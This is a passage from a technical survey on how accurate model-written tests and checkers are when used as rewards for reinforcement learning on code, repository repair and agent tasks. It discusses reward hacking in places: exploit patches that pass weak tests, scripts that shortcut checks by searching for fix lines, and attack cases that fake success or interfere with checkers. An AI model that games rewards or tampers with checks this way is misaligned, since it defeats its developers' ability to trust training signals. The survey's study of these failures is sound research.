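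Keeping the inputs on which the reference solution and a supposedly flawed program disagree may also favour impossible inputs. A valid input separates two programs only if at least one of them has a real mistake, whereas an impossible input can separate two correct programs that handle it differently. A weak validator lets these impossible inputs into the test suite.

### How often the finished suites err

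To measure a test suite's errors, researchers need programs whose correctness they know independently. For HardTests, He, Choi and colleagues sampled ten programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 Codeforces and AtCoder problems. They got the true verdicts by submitting the programs to Codeforces or running AtCoder's official tests. They also used ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They compared their suites with those from CodeContests, whose extra tests were made by randomly altering existing inputs, and from TACO, a 2023 collection for which a model wrote the inputs directly.

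The study reports TPR (which it calls recall) and precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, but not TNR. The figures below are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Suite | Precision, programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TPR, same programs | Precision, human programs | TPR, same programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
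| HardTests, directly typed inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 62.7% | 94.2% |
| HardTests, complete | 79.2% | 91.7% | 79.1% | 93.0% |

HardTests combines high precision with a high TPR, but its lead in precision depends on whose programs it checks. On human submissions, TACO is slightly more precise, though it rejects about a fifth of correct programs. The difference is biggest when a weak model attempts hard problems. At the hardest level, the reported rates imply that for every 100 correct programs Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote, TACO accepted 90 along with about 415 wrong ones, while HardTests accepted 95 along with about 75 wrong ones. These figures are rough, because the TPRs of 90%, 95% and 100% at this level suggest that the sample had only about 20 correct programs.

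Fu and colleagues report the true positive rate and true negative rate, following CodeContests+. They sampled eight programs per problem from each of three DeepSeek models.

| Suite | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 71.9% | 47.2% | 0.19 |
| CodeContests, with altered inputs | 89.1% | 84.3% | 0.73 |
| Klear-CodeTest | 91.4% | 87.8% | 0.79 |

This comparison is weaker evidence than the HardTests one, because the labels didn't come from an official judge. Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the public tests, the altered tests and their own new tests. Every correct program should therefore pass all three suites, giving each a TPR of 100%. The reported TPRs are lower, so something else must have affected the verdicts, perhaps time limits or a difference in how the researchers ran the suites. The definition also favours Klear-CodeTest on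 TNR, because any program that its tests reject counts as wrong. Even so, the TNR of Klear-CodeTest fell from 90.7% on programs from the weakest of the three models, which has 7 billion parameters, to 84.3% on programs from DeepSeek-R1, and the TNR of the public tests fell from 64.9% to 28.7%. Stronger models seem to make subtler mistakes, so a suite that works well early in training may let more wrong programs through as the policy improves.

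### What better tests did for training

He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO, on the same roughly 5,000 problems and with the same settings, using TACO's tests in one run and HardTests in the other. They tested the model on 105 LiveCodeBench problems before and after training. A single attempt succeeded 38.48% of the time before training, 36.95% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.42% after training with HardTests. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.19% to 57.14% with TACO's tests and to 64.76% with HardTests.

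Those last two percentages correspond to 60 and 68 problems, so the clearest effect is a difference of eight problems. The single-attempt results differ by about 2.5 points. In another experiment in the paper, training the model to imitate a random mixture of its own passing and failing programs gave a lower single-attempt score (32.75%) than training it on failing programs alone (34.00%), which suggests that a benchmark of this size can't reliably detect a difference of a point or two. The results consistently favor better tests, but the evidence is weak.

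Klear-CodeTest reported an improvement of similar size. Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench before training, 57.3% after training with older tests and 59.1% with the new ones. The researchers filtered the training questions separately for each suite, so the two runs may have differed in their questions as well as their tests.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to the earlier methods. They rebuilt several pipelines, limited each to about 40 tests per problem, and trained Qwen3-32B with each. The policy scored 65.25% on LiveCodeBench with the HardTests method, 65.41% with CodeContests+ and 65.75% with tests that a model had written out directly. With their own tests and the usual pass-or-fail reward, it scored 67.84%, or 66.02% without the validator. HardTests may lose its advantage when it is cut to 40 tests, or when the policy is strong enough to write few slow programs.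 Either way, high precision on a fixed set of programs didn't guarantee a better policy.

### Repairing real repositories

In repository repair, a bug usually comes with one accepted solution, the change that the project's developers made, rather than thousands. On GitHub, developers submit such a change as a pull request, often with tests for it. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 807,693 pull requests from more than 52,000 repositories into training tasks.

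A model first separates each pull request into the fix and the tests. An agent then installs the project and writes a script called evaluation.sh, whose exit code gives the reward. The script may run the developers' tests or, if these are hard to launch, new tests written by the agent. The agent can switch the project between its buggy and fixed states, and the system accepts a script only if it fails on the buggy state and passes on the fixed one. If a script is rejected, the agent tries again, for up to 100 turns. Retrying raised the share of pull requests with a working script from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set.

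A script can pass this check without running the project, by searching the source files for the lines that the fix added. Such a script would fail a rollout that fixed the bug in another way, and pass one that pasted the right lines into broken code. A separate call to the model checks each script for such shortcuts and rejects any that use them while the agent is still working. The problem is common even with strong models. On 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scripts that distinguished the two states in 85.6% of cases, but only 75.6% after scripts with shortcuts were excluded.

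Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some finished tasks still have ambiguous descriptions, installed environments that don't match the requirements, or tests that don't match the description. Mismatched tests can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. To measure these faults, the team built a quality judge, an agent that reads the description, the environment, the tests and sometimes the fix. It agreed with human labels 78.72% of the time. The judge rated SWE-Universe as good as SWE-rebench, an earlier dataset with about 21,000 tasks.

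A judge that errs on a fifth of tasks can't reliably measure small differences between datasets, though. If it were equally accurate on good and bad tasks, its J would be about 0.57, and it would measure a true difference of ten points between two datasets as less than six. The scripts are still useful overall, since reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of repairs in several programming languages.

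The check on the two states is limited because it tries the script on only one wrong version of the code and one right one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes this as recognising the reference patch (the developers' fix), which is easier than accepting other correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones. It measures those two abilities separately on 619 tasks, using candidate patches from various coding agents. The labels for those patches come from the official tests, so any fault in the tests carries over to the labels.

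### Tests added to strengthen a weak suite

Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, and they cite a defect rate of 61.9%. The figure comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), in which researchers looked for exploits, meaning patches known to be wrong that still pass a task's tests. A model then wrote additional tests to block the exploits. The 61.9% is the defect rate of these "repair tests", which repair the test suite.

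The researchers ran 111 of these tests on the reference patch. Of these, 40 passed, 65 failed, 3 crashed and 3 did not run. They counted a test as defective if it failed on the reference patch, so the defect rate is 65 out of the 105 that either passed or failed. This definition leaves out tests that are useless because they accept everything, which were also common. In a related check, the researchers ran tests that had already been judged able to block an exploit, and 61 gave a clear result. Of these, 31 blocked the exploit, 14 rejected the reference patch, and 16 accepted both the reference patch and the exploit.

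The 61.9% therefore applies to first-draft tests written for a difficult purpose, before anyone had run them on the reference patch. SWE-Universe's check on the two states would remove every such test. The figure also doesn't show that model-written tests generally reject too much. In the HardTests results, the inputs that GPT-4o typed directly accepted wrong programs far more often than they rejected correct ones. The difference probably comes from the source of the expected result. In contest problems, an accepted human program computes it, and the model mainly errs by leaving cases out. In a repair test, the model states the expected behaviour itself and may get it wrong.

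A test can pass on the reference patch and still be too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub repairs that relies on tests written by the projects' developers. A model writes tests for the code that the fix touches, then more to reject plausible but wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of the benchmark, and found 53 whose new tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch. The team revised or removed these tests. The final suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

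Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Gupta and Joshi give an example from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises whose original tests accept many programs that stricter tests reject. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. (The effect of training on these leaky tests belongs to a later section.)

### Curated suites have faults too

Careful selection by people doesn't remove the problem. An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others required behaviour that the issue description never mentioned. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that each task had at least six reviews by experienced engineers.

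OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models solved them inconsistently over repeated runs. Faulty tests are one reason models fail, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. It can't be much lower than 16%, though, because 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks even if all the others are sound.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were flawed. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which comes from tasks chosen for signs of trouble.

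The tests in SWE-bench Verified also accept some wrong patches. According to Gupta and Joshi, the audit behind the 61.9% figure found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

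## Checkers written by models for instructions and agent tasks

A developer can check model-written tests for a contest problem by running them on an accepted program, and tests for a repository repair by running them on the project's own fix. Chat instructions and agent tasks seldom come with a known correct solution. The model usually writes the checker from the task description alone, so any errors in its interpretation of the task become part of the reward.

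### A function for one instruction

The simplest checker is a function that tests one constraint on a text. For the instruction "answer in at most 100 words", a model might write a line of Python that splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns pass if there are 100 or fewer. This works for plain English prose, but it counts the dash at the start of each bullet point as a word, so a 98-word answer in five bullet points is counted as 103 words and fails. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a long Chinese essay counts as a handful of words and passes. Both errors are systematic, and a policy could learn to avoid bullet points because of the first.

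The 2024 pipeline AutoIF had a model write such functions in bulk. For each instruction, the model wrote several candidate functions, along with sample responses and the verdict each should get, and the pipeline dropped functions and samples that were inconsistent with each other. The model then translated each remaining function back into an instruction, and the pipeline dropped any function whose translation contradicted the original instruction. Back-translation should catch a function that requires at least 100 words instead of at most 100. It would probably miss the bullet-point error, because a function that counts pieces of text between spaces translates back into a word limit. The sample responses would reveal that error only if one of them had bullet points and a length close to the limit.

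Even a perfect word counter tests only the word limit, which an empty response satisfies, so something else has to check the quality of the answer. This gap may partly explain why Tülu 3 reports overoptimisation on its instruction prompts, even though people wrote its checkers.

### The making of one agent checker

Writing a checker for an agent task can be harder than doing the task. The agent needs to find only one valid solution, but the checker has to accept every valid solution, including those its writer never thought of, and reject everything else.

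Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, generated 5,723 tasks for agents that work through a Linux command line. They paired each agent skill, a short guide written by people for a common workflow, with a sketch of an imaginary user. A model then used each pair to write an instruction, a description of the starting files and a list of criteria for success. Another model scored the result from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including whether the task was solvable and whether the criteria would translate into reliable tests. The pipeline kept tasks that scored at least 4 on all five.

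One of these tasks has the agent merge student grades from three files (quiz results, a gradebook and project scores) into one table, and record in a second file every conflict between the sources. The starting files contain deliberate traps. One quiz score is missing, a grade of −1 in the gradebook stands for missing data, and three project scores read "N/A". A model received the instruction, the criteria, the starting files and the setup script, and wrote a checker in pytest, a standard Python testing tool. Its prompt told it to test only what the agent produces and to ignore the agent's messages and commands. The checker has five tests:

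1. Both output files exist.
2. The table has exactly four columns with the expected names, and the scores are decimal numbers.
3. The table has one row for every student who appears in any source.
4. Five scores, belonging to four students, have the right values. Student 101, for example, has 88.5 in the quiz file and 90.0 in the gradebook. Quiz scores take priority, so the table should show 88.5.
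5. The conflicts file contains a total and a list, and every conflict on the list goes to the source with the highest priority.

A second agent then validated the checker. The tests had to run without syntax or import errors, and all of them had to fail on the untouched starting state. A test that passes before the agent starts the task is useless or checks something that was already true. The first model repaired tests that broke either rule, and the pipeline discarded any task whose tests still broke one after three rounds of repair.

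This is half of SWE-Universe's check, which also requires a script to pass on the fixed code. This half is weak for a task like this one, because all five tests open output files that don't exist at the start, so they would fail there whatever else they contained. It therefore misses flaws like the one in the fifth test, whose assertions about conflicts sit inside a loop over the conflicts that the agent listed. An agent that never looks for conflicts can write an empty list and a total of zero, and the test will pass because the loop never runs, even though student 101's two algebra scores disagree.

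The pipeline also never runs the checker on a solution known to be correct, so it can't detect a checker that is too strict. For example, an agent that added a fifth column showing where each score came from would fail the second test. Whether that is fair depends on how precisely the instruction specified the columns.

In the next stage, DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted every task with step-by-step guidance, and about 2,300 of the 5,723 attempts passed. The rest may be genuine failures, correct work that a checker rejected, or attempts at impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues used the attempts as examples for another model to imitate, not for reinforcement learning. Training on the passing attempts alone gave worse results than training on a subset of the same size that included failures. The researchers attribute this to failed attempts covering harder tasks and showing recovery from mistakes.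 The same result could occur if checkers had wrongly rejected some correct attempts. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the difference was two tasks on an 89-task benchmark.

### Measuring checkers against hidden solutions

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write checkers when someone else holds the correct and incorrect solutions. It used 222 tasks from six public agent benchmarks, after a six-check screening removed 45 others with faulty checkers or answer keys. In 95 of the tasks, the solver has to call the right functions with the right arguments. In another 80, it acts in a simulated setting, such as a shop's order system. The other 47 are code repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

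Each model received the instruction and environment that a solver would get and had up to 90 minutes per task to write a checker. It could invent solutions to test its draft, but it saw neither the reference solution nor the hidden cases. The researchers then froze the checker and ran it on the hidden cases for that task. There were 4,993 in total:

- 1,566 were correct. These were the 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variations on them, and 504 solutions that used another implementation or took another route.
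- 3,427 were wrong. Of these, 2,629 contained ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 were attacks, which exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the checker.

Yin and colleagues calculated the true positive and true negative rates for each task and averaged them over tasks. Their main score, J as a percentage, is the sum of the two averages minus 100. They ran 19 models in a single agent framework, Pi, which is software that manages a model's calls and tools. The table shows seven of the 19, including those with the highest and lowest value of each rate.

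| Model | TPR | TNR | J | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.53 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 0.53 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 0.45 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 0.22 | 9.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 | 3.7% |

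For all 19 models, the checkers' true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct solutions accepted) was lower than their true negative rate (TNR, the share of incorrect solutions rejected). TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and TNR from 79.2% to 96.3%. Checkers written by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, failed to accept about a third of correct solutions. Across all models, some of these failures were crashes or timeouts, but for every model most were explicit rejections (98% for GPT-6-astra).

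GPT-6-astra's checkers accepted the plain reference solution on only 154 of the 222 tasks (69%), so difficulty with unusual solutions explains only part of the problem. They accepted 68% of the cosmetic variations and 57% of the solutions that took a different approach.

A developer would see different rates in training, because the researchers built the cases with a fixed mixture of near misses, attacks and rewordings that a policy's rollouts wouldn't match. Each model also wrote its checkers only once, so small differences in rank mean little.

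### Checkers that reject everything

Most of the false rejections come from checkers that return "fail" on every hidden case of their task, right or wrong, which Yin and colleagues call all-reject checkers. In the records they analysed, which cover nine of the 19 models, all-reject checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. The figures were similar for a separate set of checkers that GPT-6-astra wrote under four combinations of framework and reasoning effort. In each combination, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers were all-reject, and they caused 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections.

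The average TPR is misleading about how a typical checker behaves. In one of the four combinations (Pi with low effort), the average was 64.0%, but 123 checkers accepted every correct solution, 76 accepted none, and only 23 fell in between.

All-reject checkers have a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100%. In the same combination, removing the 75 all-reject checkers raises the average TPR from 64.0% to about 97% and lowers the average TNR from 95.0% to about 92%. J rises from 0.59 to about 0.89. Among the 147 remaining checkers, false acceptances are more common than false rejections, the opposite of the pattern in the full set.

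The policy learns nothing from a checker that rejects every response, so a developer who used these checkers would in effect train on about two thirds of the tasks. Those tasks would lean towards the kinds for which models write good checkers, and the false acceptances among them would do more harm than one would expect from the low TPR.

A worse but much rarer kind of checker rewards only wrong rollouts. Each of the four combinations had one such checker, which accepted at least one wrong solution and no correct ones.

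### One missing line in a list

One of the all-reject checkers comes from a banking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent has to submit a credit card application for a customer and record the reason for a closure. GPT-6-astra, running in Anthropic's Claude Code framework, wrote the checker.

The model-written checker was meant to reject any solution that made unrelated changes to the customer's records, which is a sensible requirement. It enforced this with an allowlist of tools, rejecting any solution that used a tool not on the list. The list omitted a query that looks up the customer's dispute history, even though the query only reads data and is in the task's public list of tools.

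The hidden correct solutions use this query. Because it wasn't on the list, the checker rejected all nine solutions for an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation", meaning a change to the data, without running any of their steps in the simulated bank. For a neighbouring banking task, the same model in a different framework wrote a checker that left the same query off its list and also rejected all nine correct solutions.

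Yin and colleagues traced 16 of GPT-6-astra's checkers, on 12 tasks, to conditions that the task never imposed. They chose these checkers to explain failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is. Here are some of the others:

- In a shop task, the customer wants to remove three office items from an order. The checker recognised office items from a list of keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones". It found two items where the task had three, and rejected all nine correct solutions.
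- In a repair of Django, a web framework, the checker rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. This was an attempt to protect the test setup, but one file of that name is an ordinary source file, and all four correct patches edited it.
- Other checkers accepted currencies only in one standard format, or device identifiers only if they were made of digits.

In the Django case, the same model wrote another checker that protected the test files without banning changes to ordinary source files. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the ban was not needed to reject bad patches.

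### Why the models' own tests miss these errors

The models tested their checkers. In 8 of the 16 cases, a solution that the model considered correct passed, but every such solution already satisfied the unjustified condition. For Django, the model's own correct patch edited `query.py`. The model fixed the patch format and reset the environment until this patch passed and two bad ones failed. None of its tests touched an `__init__.py` file, so they could not reveal the ban.

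More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Wrong solutions can't reveal an unjustified condition either, because the checker should reject them anyway. Only a correct solution that breaks the condition exposes the error, and a model that believes the condition is part of the task has no reason to write one.

In the other eight cases, which include the credit card task, the model never saw a correct solution pass. In the credit card task, its test solution failed because the model had used up its allowed runs in the simulated bank. The model acknowledged that it hadn't finished validating the checker and submitted it anyway. The test solution didn't include the dispute query, so it wouldn't have revealed the error even if it had passed.

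Passing self-tests is weak evidence that a checker is correct. For a task about cancelling restaurant bookings, GPT-5.6-sol wrote one checker in OpenAI's Codex framework and another in Pi. The Codex checker passed its self-tests but accepted none of the seven correct hidden solutions, because it required the raw text of each call to be in JSON and the self-tests had left that text out. The Pi checker's self-test could not run because a system command was missing, but the checker accepted all seven. Both checkers rejected all 20 wrong solutions.

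### Task type, framework and effort

Performance depends heavily on what the checker has to inspect. The rates below are averages over all 19 models in Pi.

| Task type | Tasks | Mean TPR | Mean TNR | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 0.85 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State of a simulated environment | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 0.35 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code repair | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 0.77 (Kimi K3) |

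For function calls, eight of the 19 models had a higher TPR than TNR, so the checkers aren't always too strict. No model reached a TPR of 50% on the state tasks, which are the closest to the agent tasks that developers want to generate in bulk. The three groups come from different benchmarks, so task type may not be the only reason their results differ.

A low rate of accepted attacks can mean that a checker rejects too much, including correct solutions. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted no attacks but only 23.0% of correct solutions. On code tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks (to one decimal place), and their J ranged from −0.26 to 0.77. The negative values may overstate how badly these checkers would do in training, because Yin and colleagues count a crash or timeout as an error on both right and wrong solutions. If a training system gives no reward when a checker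 crashes, the crash has the same effect as a rejection, so a checker that crashes on everything would have a J of −1 on the benchmark and 0 in training.

The agent framework had large effects on J, but in no consistent direction. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's J from 0.54 to 0.66, the best result of all 36 combinations of model and framework, with a TPR of 75.8% and a TNR of 90.4%. Google's Gemini CLI raised the J of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.15 and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.09. Codex lowered the J of all five models that ran in it, including OpenAI's own, by between 0.04 and 0.27. The frameworks also differed in their prompts and reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't show which component was responsible.

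Yin and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort for GPT-6-astra and found little overall difference. With high effort, J rose by 0.005 in Pi and fell by 0.013 in Claude Code. High effort helped a little on code tasks and hurt on state tasks. On function calls in Pi, the high-effort checkers accepted 63 more correct solutions but also 128 more wrong ones, and they corrected only three false acceptances.

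One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that exploration and self-testing shared a limit of 20 environment runs per task. In Pi, raising effort from low to high increased the number of tasks that hit this limit from 4 to 77 of the 127 state and code tasks. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the model at high effort hit the limit before it had written a first version of its checker, which never happened at low effort. The models used the extra effort to explore, which left no runs for testing. A larger or separate allowance for tests might change the result, but the researchers didn't try one.

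### Tasks that nobody can finish

A good checker is no help if the environment makes the task impossible. In their survey, Li and colleagues regard correctness as the best-established part of evaluating synthetic environments, ahead of diversity, complexity and realism. Methods for measuring correctness exist, but unrepaired environments can score poorly on them.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a model generate 500 websites in six fields, including online shopping, banking and healthcare. Each site had 15 to 30 pages, a database, and a set of tasks with completion conditions, for a total of 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks had a sequence of actions, within a length limit, that satisfied the completion condition. Some of the others may have longer solutions, but people succeeded on only 36.9% of the tasks, so the limit probably didn't exclude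 many solvable ones.

Individual pages usually looked plausible, but they didn't fit together properly. Links led nowhere, the database contradicted what a page displayed, or a workflow lacked a step. In a hypothetical example, the task is to change an order's delivery address, but the site has no button for editing orders. The completion condition correctly checks the database for the new address, which no sequence of clicks can put there. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, 4.9 of which blocked a task. Missing controls and steps were less common than bad content or broken links, but were the most likely to make a task impossible.

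Simple rules that looked for broken links and invalid records raised the share of solvable tasks only to 53.2%. A fuller process of checking and repair raised it to 94.8%, and people then succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks. The human success rate is more independent evidence that the tasks are solvable, because the repair process aimed to give every task a working sequence of actions.

The test on the untouched starting state can't catch impossible tasks, because it only requires the checker to fail there, and an impossible task's checker fails whatever the agent does. In a training log, an impossible task, an all-reject checker and a task that is too hard for the policy all appear as a row of zeros.

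Impossible tasks may harm training as well as waste computation when the reward isn't simply pass or fail. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy credit for partial progress, such as reaching a required page. With the full repair process, their policy succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on unseen sites. Without the step that looks for impossible tasks, the solvable share of tasks fell to 75.6% and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5%. Partial credit can reward the policy for steps toward a goal it can't reach, which could explain some of the drop. The policy had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the effect may be a different size in a language model.

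## What random reward errors do to training

The effect of a faulty check on training depends on how often it errs and on which rollouts. Random errors are the simplest case to analyse, because the check accepts every correct rollout with one fixed probability and every wrong rollout with another. Few of the checkers described so far behave this way, since most of their errors recur on the same tasks. Random errors are still a useful baseline, because any damage they cause comes from the error rates alone.

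### From error rates to a learning signal

J equals TPR minus the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong rollouts that the check accepts. On average, a correct rollout earns a reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put both cases in one line:

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

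The expected reward is FPR + J = TPR for a correct rollout, whose true reward is 1, and FPR for a wrong one, whose true reward is 0.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. Every rollout's expected reward contains the same FPR, so the subtraction removes it, leaving J times the signal from a perfect check. The invented check from the first section has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.10, so J is 0.65. In a group of 8 with 2 correct rollouts, the expected mean reward is 0.2625. After the subtraction, a correct rollout's expected reward is 0.75 − 0.2625 = +0.4875 and a wrong one's is 0.10 − 0.2625 = −0.1625. A perfect check would give +0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying those by 0.65 gives the same values.

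GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors therefore multiply the update by J and by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. In the example that ratio is about 0.43/0.44, so J accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

The derivation holds only if errors depend solely on whether the rollout is correct. If a check accepts wrong answers more often when they contain a certain phrase, subtracting the group mean no longer cancels the false positives, because some rollouts in the group have the phrase and others don't. Training then favours the phrase.

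### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues used this result to work out how accuracy changes over a whole training run. They treat each task as a choice between a correct and a wrong kind of answer, and follow the probability p that the policy picks a wrong one. On average, GRPO changes p at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. J / σ is the average advantage of a correct rollout minus that of a wrong one. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from sampling, because a group provides little training signal when its rollouts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The other arises because updates change a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1.

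Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns the task. If J is 0, the policy drifts by chance. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the policy gets worse until it always fails. Rad and colleagues conclude that a noisy check with positive J affects how fast the policy learns but not the final result, so training with J = 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect check.

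This conclusion assumes that the update steps are small, that the rollouts come from the current policy, and that the policy occasionally solves the task, since GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears. The formula describes an average, and with 8 rollouts per group the actual path fluctuates around it. The formula also treats each task separately, although a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

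The result about where the policy ends up also fails if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long training continues. Rad and colleagues derive this case too, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the endpoint is strictly worse than with clean rewards.

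### The programming experiments

To test the analysis, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They ran the real tests and then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. After 1,410 steps, they measured the share of 594 held-out problems the model solved in a single attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

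| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the order predicted by the analysis, with gains when J is above 0, almost no change at 0 and a loss below it. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to test whether noisy training would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than expected from the formula, since a signal that weak should push the policy down far more slowly than a perfect check pushes it up. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may write longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as 0, adding false negatives and lowering J further.

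The two runs at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the run with only false positives did worse. The gap J / σ early in training explains this better than Rad and colleagues' account, which is based on how quickly the last errors disappear late in training. At 12.8% accuracy, the check with only false negatives accepts about 4% of all rollouts, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The check with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reward that few rollouts receive has a larger effect. Rad and colleagues' formulas predict faster late progress for the run with only false positives, even though that run did worse.

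Those values assume very large groups. Counting every possible outcome for a group of 8 gives gaps of 0.75 and 0.60, so the check with only false negatives keeps an advantage of about 25%. By the same calculation, the advantage disappears when the policy solves half its attempts and reverses at higher success rates. This suggests that, at equal J, false positives do more harm than false negatives mainly on tasks the policy usually fails.

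### One check on an easy task and a hard one

As the first section showed, a larger share of a check's rewards goes to wrong rollouts when the task is harder. This also affects the groups that GRPO learns from. Suppose a check has a 5% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate, so J is 0.65, and the policy solves one task in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%.

| | Solved 20% of the time | Solved 2% of the time |
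|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts accepted, per 1,000 | 140 | 14 |
| Wrong rollouts accepted, per 1,000 | 40 | 49 |
| Share of rewards that go to correct rollouts | 78% | 22% |
| Groups of 8 whose rewards differ | 80% | 41% |
| Share of those groups with no correct rollout | 7% | 71% |

On the harder task, most groups that change the policy contain no correct rollout. The policy can still learn, because a correct rollout is 14 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. If the errors are random, false positives reward different mistakes each time and their effects mostly cancel, while the rewards for correct rollouts add up. But this takes many groups, and a training system that discards groups with equal rewards will fill its batches mostly with misleading ones.

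J can also be a poor guide to which error to fix first. Removing every false negative from this check raises J from 0.65 to 0.95, but on the harder task it raises the share of rewards going to correct rollouts only from 22% to 29%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead raises J only to 0.69 but raises that share to 59%.

### Flipping rewards on purpose

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO, GRPO's predecessor, and flipped rewards by question. On a flipped question, every correct rollout earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% on clean rewards. With 50% flipped, which makes the average J zero, the policy didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the average J was still 0.4.

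Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared ways of distributing the same amount of noise. They trained with GRPO on 374 short Python exercises from MBPP, each with three tests, and scored the policy by the share of tests it passed on 90 other exercises. In one setting they flipped all the results in a group of rollouts, and in another they flipped the results of individual rollouts. They drew new flips each time a task came up.

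When a whole group of rollouts shared each reward flip, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean score of 89.0 at every tested rate up to 20%. It lost about 2 points at 30% and far more at 40% and above. These small losses are within the uncertainty, with a 95% interval at 20% that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual rollouts instead, a 10% rate lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. Flipping single test results independently lowered it to 85.4. GLM4 9B also did worse with both kinds of independent flip than with shared flips, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

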